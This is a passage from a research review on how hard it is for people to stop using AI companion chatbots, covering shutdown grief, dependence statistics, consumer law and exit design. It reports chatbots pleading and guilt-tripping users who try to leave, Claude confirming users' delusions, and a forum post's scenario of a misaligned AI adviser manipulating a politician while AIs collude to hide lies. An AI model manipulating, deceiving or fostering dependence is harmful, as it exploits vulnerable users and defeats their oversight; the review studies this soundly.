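Do and colleagues summarize research by Banks, who collected accounts from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it closed. Users often described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Lai notes that users who saw the companion as a persona that could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead.

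Character.AI's restrictions on minors are the closest thing to a forced exit for teenagers. The company faced legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Do and colleagues, citing *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), report that some users found the loss highly distressing.

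Poonsiriwong and co-authors studied several companion communities and found that people's reactions depended partly on how final the ending seemed and how much control they felt they had. This suggests that choosing to leave would be easier than being shut out. But accounts from such communities can't show how many teenagers the ban distressed, how many barely noticed it, and how many opened another app.

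### China after 15 July 2026

Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. The same day, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the features that let users create companions in their large general-purpose assistants, Doubao and Qwen. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Qwen's companions disappeared at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang. Other companion services made adjustments and kept operating, so many users could still use one.

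One user in the article, a 24-year-old student called Li, had talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day. Li credits the character with pulling her out of self-doubt and says the platform "effectively ended our relationship".

A woman called Chen had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months, or well over 100 a day. Sixth Tone describes this as an addiction that made her cling harder to the past. Even so, she felt a wave of grief rather than relief at the shutdown. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex on a third platform. Neither replacement felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

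Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, found similar efforts in 89 posts and 3,430 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others moved it to another service, rebuilt it with software they partly controlled, or stopped investing in it. Many did several of these at once. The study examined what people did and why, so its sample can't show which response was most common.

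The study's evidence is thinnest for the period after the shutdown. When the researchers collected the discussions, 14 of the 34 posts sampled from that period were no longer public, compared with 10 of the 56 from before it. Nobody knows why those posts disappeared. If people delete such posts once they have moved on, the remaining posts underrepresent users who recovered.

### Can another companion take its place?

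Users can copy a companion's description, pictures and chat history to another service. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) identifies moving to other platforms as one way people try to preserve a relationship when a model changes. Moving doesn't reliably work. A user in Yuan and colleagues' sample found that the transferred companion "felt like someone different". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, one user copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another said that a character recreated elsewhere would not feel like the companion they had known.

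Users sometimes succeed in transferring a companion to a new model. One member of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied said that saved conversations and a daily ritual had preserved the relationship through the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Another was less successful because GPT-5 responded that it was not the same being and would not pretend to be.

Switching to another AI companion can still leave a user exposed to manipulation, whether or not the replacement works. The user has a reason to go back to the original if the replacement fails. If it succeeds, the user has formed the same bond with another company's companion, and that company may have the same incentives and now has the intimate history that makes a person easier to influence.

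### Is the bond an attachment?

The previous section described De Freitas's argument that companion users show all four signs of an attachment relationship. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, apply a stricter test to robots. They start from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's five criteria for an affectional bond:

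- It lasts.
- It is with a particular figure whom no other can replace.
- It matters emotionally.
- The person wants to stay close to that figure.
- Involuntary separation causes distress.

An affectional bond is an attachment only if it also provides security. The person must turn to the companion for comfort when threatened, ill or exhausted, and draw enough confidence from it to explore. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier reviewers that no current relationship between a human and a robot qualifies as an attachment. They argue that robot researchers often claim one without testing for this security.

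Forced separations provide evidence on two of the five criteria. Users' grief suggests that separation causes distress, and the failed replacements suggest that one companion can't simply stand in for another. But the users who rejected a copy knew it was a copy. A fairer test would offer them the original and the copy without saying which was which.

People mourn those they love even if they never relied on them for protection, so mourning an AI companion does not show that it provided security. Finding another source of comfort before quitting therefore matters mainly for people who turn to a companion in a crisis, such as a panic attack. Someone who is very fond of a companion but does not rely on it in this way will be sad to lose it, but is in less danger.

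### How long does the distress last?

Most of this research covers only the first month.

| Research | Time observed after the loss |
|---|---|
| Lai, GPT-4o protest | About 1 week |
| Do and colleagues, 19 disruptions | 14 days |
| De Freitas and colleagues, Replika, 2024 paper | 26 days |
| Yuan and colleagues, Chinese shutdowns | 26 days |
| Replika and ChatGPT updates, as Boles reports | 30 days |

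After Replika's update, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, apart from a single day. The negativity may have lasted longer, because the data stopped at the end of February, while the feature was still missing. Wu collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o over eight months, but posts found through a hashtag come only from people who are still protesting. People who recover and stop posting drop out of all these datasets.

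That bias makes it hard to say whether lasting distress is common. De Freitas himself expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average person, and suspects that some have fewer friends offline. The experience of the ChatGPT users who were paid to abstain for two weeks suggests that most people who use AI for practical tasks would cope without it, but it doesn't show how someone would react to losing an AI they regard as a partner.

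Relief is even harder to detect. Joyful posts also became more frequent after Replika's update, but De Freitas and colleagues found that these were mostly jokes, irony, nostalgia and tips for getting round the filter. People who were glad to be free of Replika would have had little reason to stay in a forum for its users, so the lack of posts expressing relief is weak evidence that few people felt it.

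## Which users can leave, and which cannot?

People who publicly mourn an AI companion are probably a small minority of those who have tried one. Most people who download a companion app stop using it within weeks. This suggests that leaving is easy for the typical user, but it is much weaker evidence that leaving is easy for people who still use the app a year later.

### Most people drift away

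Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps*, a vendor's compilation, estimates that most companion apps lose 60% to 70% of their users in the first week and keep only 5% to 15% for a month. Game Industry Library reports that the companion game Bside kept 25% of its players for a week, compared with an industry norm of 11% to 13%. These benchmarks are rough, since 25% would be below average by Kapex's figures, but both sources imply that most new users leave within a week.

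Subscription records are more reliable, although they cover AI apps of every kind. According to RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app makers, 6.1% of people on monthly plans for AI apps still subscribe a year later, compared with 9.5% for other apps. On annual plans, the figures are 21.1% and 30.7%. *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* (2023) also reported that AI apps lost people faster, with median one-month retention of 42%, compared with 63% for other consumer apps.

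People who use a chatbot only because a study assigned it to them don't seem to get hooked easily either. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which first-year students texted a chatbot, texted a student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal. Afterwards, those with a human partner were the most likely to keep going, followed by the chatbot group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games in a trial of 183 people. When it ended, 14 people kept using the chatbot and 40 kept playing the games.

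Some people also leave after a long period of heavy use. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes an interview participant who used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months and then needed it less. But another participant started by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots for emotional support.

Most of these users probably leave because they are bored or no longer need the chatbot. Their leaving shows that uninterested users can leave freely, but a chatbot that bores its users was unlikely to manipulate them for long anyway.

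### Why the remaining users are different

The longer subscribers stay, the less likely they are to leave. At the AI apps that RevenueCat classes as poor at keeping subscribers, only 30.2% of people on monthly plans renew the first time, but by the third month the renewal rate is 68.5%. At the apps with the best retention, the rate rises from 57.9% to 79.5%. Either the people who leave easily have already gone, or those who stayed have formed a stronger habit.

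An example with invented numbers shows how this changes who is using an app. Suppose 100 people download it every month, 90 of them use it for one month, and the other 10 use it for two years. Once the app has been running for a few years, its users at any moment number

$$90 \times 1 + 10 \times 24 = 330$$

and 240 of them, or 73%, are long-term users. Nine in ten people leave quickly, yet nearly three-quarters of current users belong to the tenth who don't.

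Long-term users are also common in real samples. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of whom had used it for more than a year. Only people who had used it for over a month could take part, which raises that share. Apptopia, an app-data firm, estimates that users of the Character.AI app spend an average of almost 2.5 hours a day on it.

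*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users over time and found that 108 respondents to the later survey had stopped using it. People who had used it more intensively at the start were less likely to stop, as in the first section's example of casual and heavy users.

### Lonely people with few contacts

Only 11.8% of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. But 51.0% described their most-used chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", so many people may come to see a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one.

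People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. The likelihood was about three percentage points higher for people whose social circle was one standard deviation smaller. But circle size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the differences between people, so having few friends is a poor predictor of who will use a chatbot as a companion.

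Companionship users reported lower well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. The gap was larger among those who disclosed more about themselves when Zhang and colleagues classified people by their main reason for use, but disclosure made no significant difference when they classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. Of the most personal conversations, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

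None of this shows that isolated people would be better off leaving. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* says that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being. But the estimates in the paper's latest version imply that more intense chatbot use in general went with higher well-being, especially among people with small networks (0.36 for those whose network size was one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.14 for those one above). Companionship use did not detectably make up for having few friends, but the survey questioned people only once, so unhappy people may just be more likely to seek a companion.

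### Does the chatbot make people lonelier?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use comes first. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. In each round, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

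Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This could become a vicious circle, in which the people with the most reason to leave become less and less inclined to do so. But on a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared: people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn warn that their analysis was exploratory. Surveys like theirs can show which change came first, but something else, such as a worsening illness, could still cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

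A large experiment provides stronger evidence about cause. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants in total, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Yet they rated the conversations as enjoyable, so their immediate experience gave them little reason to stop.

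In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, loneliness fell slightly when people gave up AI, which fits the French result. The two trials suggest that the average user does not become lonelier by leaving. But neither trial specifically recruited isolated people, who may benefit less from the time they would free up. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined, though she does not mention a comparison group.

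Simple comparisons between heavier and lighter users can mislead. In the trial by Fang and colleagues described earlier, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this could mean either that heavy use is harmful or that struggling people use chatbots more. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use mattered more.

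### Minors

Much less is known about minors, because all the surveys and trials on loneliness described above recruited adults or university students. The teenagers' Reddit posts discussed earlier can't show how common relapse is. Leaving is probably different for minors because they have had less practice at judging whether someone is treating them well, and because a parent can decide for them. But a parent has to know about the companion to do that, and a teenager who has found it comforting may look for another.

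### What the companies have counted

Developers of general-purpose assistants can search conversations for signs of dependence and crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show such signs in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The rates below come from a summary of that research published by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

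| Sign | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of ChatGPT users per week |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of ChatGPT users per week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of ChatGPT users per week |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 Claude conversations |
| Severe attachment to the AI | About 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations |
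| Severe reliance or dependency | About 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations |

These shares are small, but the number of users is very large. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the earlier shares still held, about

$$0.0015 \times 900{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}350{,}000$$

people would show signs of heightened attachment in a typical week, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

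The true numbers could be quite different. OpenAI notes that a search for something so rare can flag more unaffected people than affected ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users would by itself produce a figure of 0.10%, two-thirds of the reported 0.15%. The figure could also be too low, because people can be strongly attached to a chatbot without saying so. The Claude figures count conversations, so they can't be converted into a share of users.

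The figures are far below the 23% of participants who showed signs of dependency in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, but the companies were looking for much clearer signs.

### The heaviest users

MIT Media Lab reports that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group often had emotional conversations with it. People in this group were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

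Sharma and colleagues describe users who were severely dependent on Claude. They consulted it from 40 to more than 300 times in a conversation about work, parenting, health and relationships, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching message limits. Some kept coming back after saying they intended to act independently, so they had apparently decided to rely on it less and failed.

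Most of the dependent users had some support from other people, but a substantial share had lost their support or gave no sign of having any. Some dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful. Suggesting that these users talk to a friend instead may not help them much.

The most attached users also seemed to be at greater risk of harm. Among conversations that could plausibly distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, and the ratings came from another Claude model. They were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale.

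### People in a crisis

Users whose delusions a chatbot reinforces may be the least likely to see a reason to leave. In the most serious cases that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them. The users asked for confirmation, treated each answer as proof and built on it, often over 30 or more exchanges.

Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in about one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%). Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most kept their false beliefs, and Anthropic found that they continued to rate their conversations favorably. Ending a relationship may also remove someone who would have told them to stop using the AI.

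Users were more likely to notice a problem when Claude had written a personal message for them. Some immediately regretted sending it and said things like "it wasn't me". They had good reason to stop asking for such messages, but they had already sent the harmful one. Detected cases of this kind made up about 0.018% of conversations, and the true rate is probably higher because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

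The figures on suicidal users show how many people might be at risk, not how many a chatbot has harmed. Many of these users would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have no one else to tell. OpenAI says a California court has combined mental-health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. Lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but not how often it happens.

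Someone in a crisis will also find it hard to compare products or search for a cancellation page. Whether they come to harm probably depends less on their ability to leave than on how the chatbot responds and whether another person steps in.

### People who never chose the chatbot

An employee whose job requires an AI system can end a conversation but can't stop using the system without an exemption or a new job. They can still refuse to discuss personal topics with it, such as their marriage, but that won't help if the system slants the document summaries they have to read for work.

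The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives examples of how AI spreads through institutions. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to put leading models on every Pentagon network, though this does not mean that everyone has to use them. Many legislative staff use AI assistants to summarize bills, so a politician who has never opened a chatbot may still rely on AI.

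People can also deal with AI without knowing it. The post describes how Canadian politician Rob Ashton's campaign used ChatGPT to answer constituents' questions on Reddit, and how AI-written posts by a supposed whistleblower at a food delivery company fooled hundreds of thousands of people. Readers of such posts haven't consented to a conversation with an AI, and they can't decide to leave one without knowing they are in it.

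Unwanted calls and advertisements are different because people can usually tell that they are unwanted. Hanging up is easy, and the experiment on Meta's platforms showed that most people ignore advertisements. But a blocked sender can use another account, so ending one contact does not prevent the next.

### When the adviser is too useful to leave

The same forum post argues that users will lose more by leaving as AI improves. Its example is a politician advised by a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its users and developers did not intend. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later claims that a trusted human adviser is disloyal, believing it seems sensible, because its surprising claims have usually been true. In the example, politicians who refuse to trust such AIs move more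 slowly and lose to those who trust them.

A simple calculation captures the trade-off. Suppose each piece of good advice is worth *v* to a user, each piece of manipulated advice costs them *h*, and a share *q* of the advice is manipulated. Staying pays as long as (1 − *q*)*v* is greater than *qh*, which is the same as

$$q < \frac{v}{v+h}$$

If each piece of manipulated advice does 50 units of harm and each piece of good advice provides 1 unit of benefit, the user should leave once more than about 2% of the advice is manipulated. If good advice provides 10 units of benefit, the user should stay until the share reaches about 17%. A more useful adviser can therefore manipulate more often before the user should leave, even when the user knows exactly how often it happens.

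A user would lose almost nothing by switching to an honest rival whose advice was just as good. According to the post, competition probably won't reliably provide such a rival, because AI systems might collude or be unable to observe one another's lies. People who hear two capable systems disagree might also give up on working out which is right.

One commenter replied that this story was plausible only for superintelligent systems. Human technical advisers are often biased too, for instance by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. The commenter also expected developers to control their systems' output on the most important issues.

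The post's author replied that human advisers reach fewer decision-makers and leave them to do most of their own thinking, whereas an AI might summarize nearly everything a politician reads. The author meant AI systems that outperform people at every remote job. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such systems, but thought the problem was the systems' competence, not their persuasiveness.

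By the end, they disagreed mainly about how capable AI must be before deferring to it becomes dangerous, and less about whether people would defer. A politician who can still check an AI's advice has some protection without leaving, but one who can't would struggle to tell that leaving was necessary. Leaving can become harder even without superintelligence or deception, as it already has for software developers who turn down paid work because it prohibits AI.

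### How the groups compare

In the table, (E) marks judgments based on evidence and (I) marks those based on inference. Here, "leaving" means quitting the product, except for people who never chose to use it.

| Group | Would they notice in time? | Can they leave? | What would leaving cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Seldom, if the steering is subtle (E) | Yes, and most do within weeks (E) | Little (E) |
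| Lonely people with few contacts | Seldom, because the conversations are pleasant (I) | Less easily than casual users (I) | It may feel high but prove low (I) |
| Minors | Some recognize overuse (E) | Some try and relapse (E) | A lot for those who rely on it daily (I) |
| The heaviest users | Some notice and carry on (E) | They are less likely to stop than lighter users (E) | A lot (E) |
| People in a delusional crisis | Rarely (E) | Probably not without help (I) | Little in practical terms (I) |
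| People in a suicidal crisis | Unclear (I) | Unclear (I) | A lot if the chatbot is their main support (I) |
| Employees required to use AI | As seldom as other users (I) | Only with an exemption or a new job (I) | Possibly their job (I) |
| People reached by undisclosed AI | Often not (E) | They can end one contact but not prevent the next (I) | Little (I) |
| Professionals who depend on AI | Less often as its advice improves (I) | Yes, but many are unwilling (E) | A lot (E) |

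## Can design and law make leaving easier?

Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may treat a business practice as unfair only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury it caused. That means the easier it is to leave a manipulative chatbot, the weaker the unfairness case against the company behind it. Lawmakers in China and several American states have begun to regulate the process of leaving.

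### Could the user reasonably have avoided it?

A practice is legally unfair only if it meets three conditions in section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must be "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves", and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

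The conditions go back to a letter that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. The commissioners wrote that they normally relied on consumers to compare products and avoid the bad ones, but stepped in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. They didn't expect buyers to hire experts to test every product, even though doing so would prevent almost any injury. One precedent they cited was a 1972 case involving the Arthur Murray dance studio, in which teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract.

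In a similar case against a companion app whose character pleads with users whenever they say goodbye, the company would have a decent defense. Users can close the app without answering, whereas a dance student facing several salesmen had much less choice. Most people who try a companion app stop using it within weeks, and in the experiments with Jessie, manipulative farewells delayed people by a minute or two at most.

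The FTC could answer that the plea is itself an obstacle, because it comes just as the user tries to leave. It could add that some users are much easier to influence than others. Its 1980 letter cites sellers who promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A 14-year-old, or a lonely adult who has confided in a companion for a year, might be similarly susceptible. People also can't avoid an influence they haven't noticed.

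The FTC would still have to prove substantial injury, which usually means lost money and sometimes a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. A small harm to a large number of people can be, however. Manipulative farewells cost users an estimated 16 seconds per goodbye, so for an app with a million users who each say goodbye once a day, the yearly total is

$$\frac{16 \times 365 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}600} \approx 1.6 \text{ million hours}$$

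It is unclear whether lost time would count. An AI companion that starts arguments and then charges users for the messages they need to reconcile would be an easier legal target.

The condition about benefits helps the FTC because only the benefits of the practice count, not those of the whole product. An AI companion may comfort its users, but pleading with them when they try to leave adds very little comfort. The FTC would find it harder to make a case against a generally warm manner, since many people like warmth.

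The test therefore seems usable against guilt-laden farewells that target children or keep a paying user from cancelling, but it is poorly suited to cases where an adult gradually becomes attached to a chatbot that never does anything outrageous.

Section 5(n) applies only to unfairness, so governments can avoid the problem by alleging deception, which is a separate offense. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A legislature can also settle the matter in advance. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) declares every violation of its companion chatbot rules an unfair or deceptive act under state law, so a case does not depend on whether a child could have closed the app.

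This fits a wider change that the legal scholar Herrine describes. For four decades, federal regulators of both parties mostly tried to keep consumers informed and let them choose among sellers. More recently, some regulators also began to justify their actions as protecting vulnerable people.

### What the new rules require

| Rule | Status | Leaving | Reminders | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
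| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Require an easy way out and forbid obstructing it | Every two hours of continuous use | Ban inducing dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No rule | Every three hours, minors only | No rule |
| New York's first companion law | In force | No rule | Every three hours | No rule |
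| New York's second law | From January 2027 | No separate rule, but its ban on building dependence may cover some farewells | As under the first law | Bans building emotional dependence in minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Forbids simulated guilt or distress, minors only | Every three hours, or hourly for minors | Bans excessive praise, promoting isolation and similar techniques, minors only |
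| Oregon SB 1546 | From January 2027 | Forbids simulated distress and appeals to guilt, minors only | Every three hours, minors only | Bans rewards meant to maximize time, minors only |
| EU AI Act | Ban in force since February 2025 | Forbids obstruction only if it meets the test for harmful manipulation | Notice that it is AI, but no repeated reminder | Bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |

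China's Measures come closest to giving users a right to leave. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the user by continuing the interaction (full Japanese translation of the Measures in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). This protects adults as well as children. Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent.

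The fines under China's rules are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest at about $30,000, which applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would cost a large company far more.

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Washington and Oregon laws as a new generation that extends to engagement and design. Both forbid chatbots from simulating loneliness or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) also forbids any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy in those situations, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

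De Freitas and colleagues found several tactics, and these definitions cover some better than others. They plainly cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" A curiosity hook such as "I took a selfie today" involves no distress or guilt, yet it held people longest in the experiment. Washington's general ban on manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship might still cover such a hook, but Oregon's rule on goodbyes seems not to. The Chinese wording does cover it, because it forbids continuing the interaction whatever the emotional content.

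The American protections against manipulating users who try to leave cover only minors. In Washington and Oregon, they depend on what the company knows or should know about a user's age, though Washington's also apply if the chatbot is directed at minors. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged Washington to extend its ban to adults, many of whom are vulnerable too, but the final law didn't do so.

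California also passed a weaker law than its legislators had considered. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and required reminders for everyone. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the version that became law, omits the restriction on rewards and requires the three-hour reminders only for users the company knows are minors. Levy reports that California has since passed another law requiring developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

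New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further. It bans a dozen features for under-18s, and Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists building emotional dependency among them. Violations can cost a company up to $25,000, and the state will run a public website for complaints. Companies will also have to check users' ages and, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, offer a method that doesn't rely on government identification.

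The EU's ban is broader in that it covers AI of every kind and users of every age, and applies whether or not the victim could have avoided the harm. But it is narrower in that the manipulation must materially distort someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An assistant that tricked people out of their savings might qualify, but a chatbot that kept them talking for an extra minute would not.

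The other rules largely don't cover shopping and work assistants. China excludes work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and the American companion laws have similar exceptions. Oregon's definition of a companion is especially narrow. Among other requirements, the system must ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a character that waits for the user to bring up feelings could fall outside the definition.

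### Do reminders make anyone leave?

Reminders are the most common measure in these laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require some form of notice that the user is talking to AI. But direct trials of break reminders in chatbots are hard to find, and what is known about labels and time limits gives little reason to expect reminders to work well.

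In the disclosure experiment described earlier, a prominent AI label did not reduce persuasion, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI. Companion users usually know this too. The woman whose Character.AI partner threatened suicide was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a person. Someone like her would learn nothing new from a notice every three hours saying that she is talking to AI.

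The reminders also seem to come too late. In the experiments on political persuasion, conversations with a median length of 14 minutes were enough to change people's attitudes. A three-hour reminder would take nearly 13 times as long to appear. Even users of the Character.AI app, who by one estimate average almost 2.5 hours a day on it, would usually not see the reminder, because it counts only continuous use. Li, the Chinese student who talked to her companion for more than five hours a day, might have seen one or two under China's rule if she rarely took a break.

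Washington requires chatbots to show minors a notice every hour, but the notice has to say only that the chatbot is not human. California and Oregon require a less frequent reminder, which must suggest a break.

Time limits have stronger evidence. The self-set phone limits described earlier reduced use for 12 weeks. China requires a mode for minors with options for limiting time, which resembles those limits more than a pop-up does. But teenagers may not respect a limit that someone else has set.

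A reminder could also harm someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to, because they may take a sudden "this is not a person" as a rejection. This is a guess based on related evidence, such as users' grief when Replika's companions became cold, rather than a finding about reminders. But it is a good reason to test reminders on isolated and distressed users before requiring them for everyone.

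The laws could have produced better evidence. Oregon and Washington make companies publish how often they refer users to crisis services, and from July 2027 California will make them report it to a state office, which will publish it. But none of the three states makes companies report how long sessions last or how many people stop after a reminder. China does require safety assessments to cover how long people use a service. If companies released the data, researchers could compare teenagers in Washington, who will get hourly notices, with teenagers in Oregon from January 2027.

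Easier cancellation can also leave most of the harm in place. Rauh and colleagues found most of the companion apps they tested confusing to cancel. Chen and Hiniker describe a precedent from online dating, where an FTC order made Match Group simplify cancellation after the company used misleading notifications about admirers. But in the invented example from the first section, a cancel button that always worked prevented only slightly more harm, because most of the losses happened at other steps.

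### Designing a better ending

The simplest design is for the chatbot to accept a goodbye. Ant Design's *结束*, a Chinese guideline for AI interfaces, treats "exit", "cancel", "stop", "never mind" and "goodbye" as commands that end the operation. Under this guideline, the chatbot should not ask for confirmation unless the user would lose significant progress, and designers should assume that users who have said they are finished have stopped paying attention. A companion built this way would reply with one short farewell and stop. Flourish's record in the audit of companion apps suggests this is feasible.

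The exception is a goodbye that may mean suicide, because a chatbot that matched keywords and went silent would fail that person badly. China's rules and the three state laws quoted above all require some response to signs of suicidal intent, so a well-designed chatbot needs to distinguish "goodbye, I have work tomorrow" from a last message.

Tapering is a slower way to quit. The user chooses an end date, the app lowers a daily limit each week, and the companion stops sending messages first. This makes less sense for habit than one might expect. In the habit model described earlier, 30% of the habit stock survives three weeks without use. Someone who halves their use for those three weeks keeps

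$$0.30 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.70}{0.30}\right) = 0.65$$

or 65% of it. (The fraction 0.70/0.30 is the ratio of normal use to the habit stock when use is steady.) If they then stop completely, about 20% is left after another three weeks, compared with 9% for someone who stopped at the start. Tapering is more promising for people who depend on a companion for comfort, because it gives them time to find comfort elsewhere.

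When a company ends the relationship, it can at least plan the ending. China requires advance notice of a shutdown where possible, and OpenAI gave notice before it permanently retired GPT-4o. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University interviewed by Sixth Tone, wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. She thinks users recover only when others acknowledge their distress.

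China also gives users options to copy and delete their chat records. A copy makes it easier to switch to another companion, though the new one may be just as manipulative. It doesn't guarantee a faithful transfer either. Doubao's servers weren't connected to those of its sister app Maoxiang, so users doubted that their characters would arrive as they knew them. Deletion makes it easier to quit altogether, since there is less to go back to.

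Developers could also make chatbots that people find easier to leave, such as the colder models that Kirk and colleagues tested. Before the main trial, the researchers checked with 297 people that their adjustment changed the model's manner without making its answers much less coherent. The colder models were about as helpful as the warmer ones. The warmer models made people feel more understood by 10 points out of 100 and increased their reliance on the chatbot by almost 3 points.

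The colder models were less engaging, by seven points on average, so a company competing for attention has a reason not to use them. Kirk and colleagues also warn that developers typically train on people's short-term preferences, which overstate how much they will like a relationship-seeking AI later. Asking testers for their opinion after a month would partly correct this. The best setting is probably near neutral, since an unusually large share of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards.

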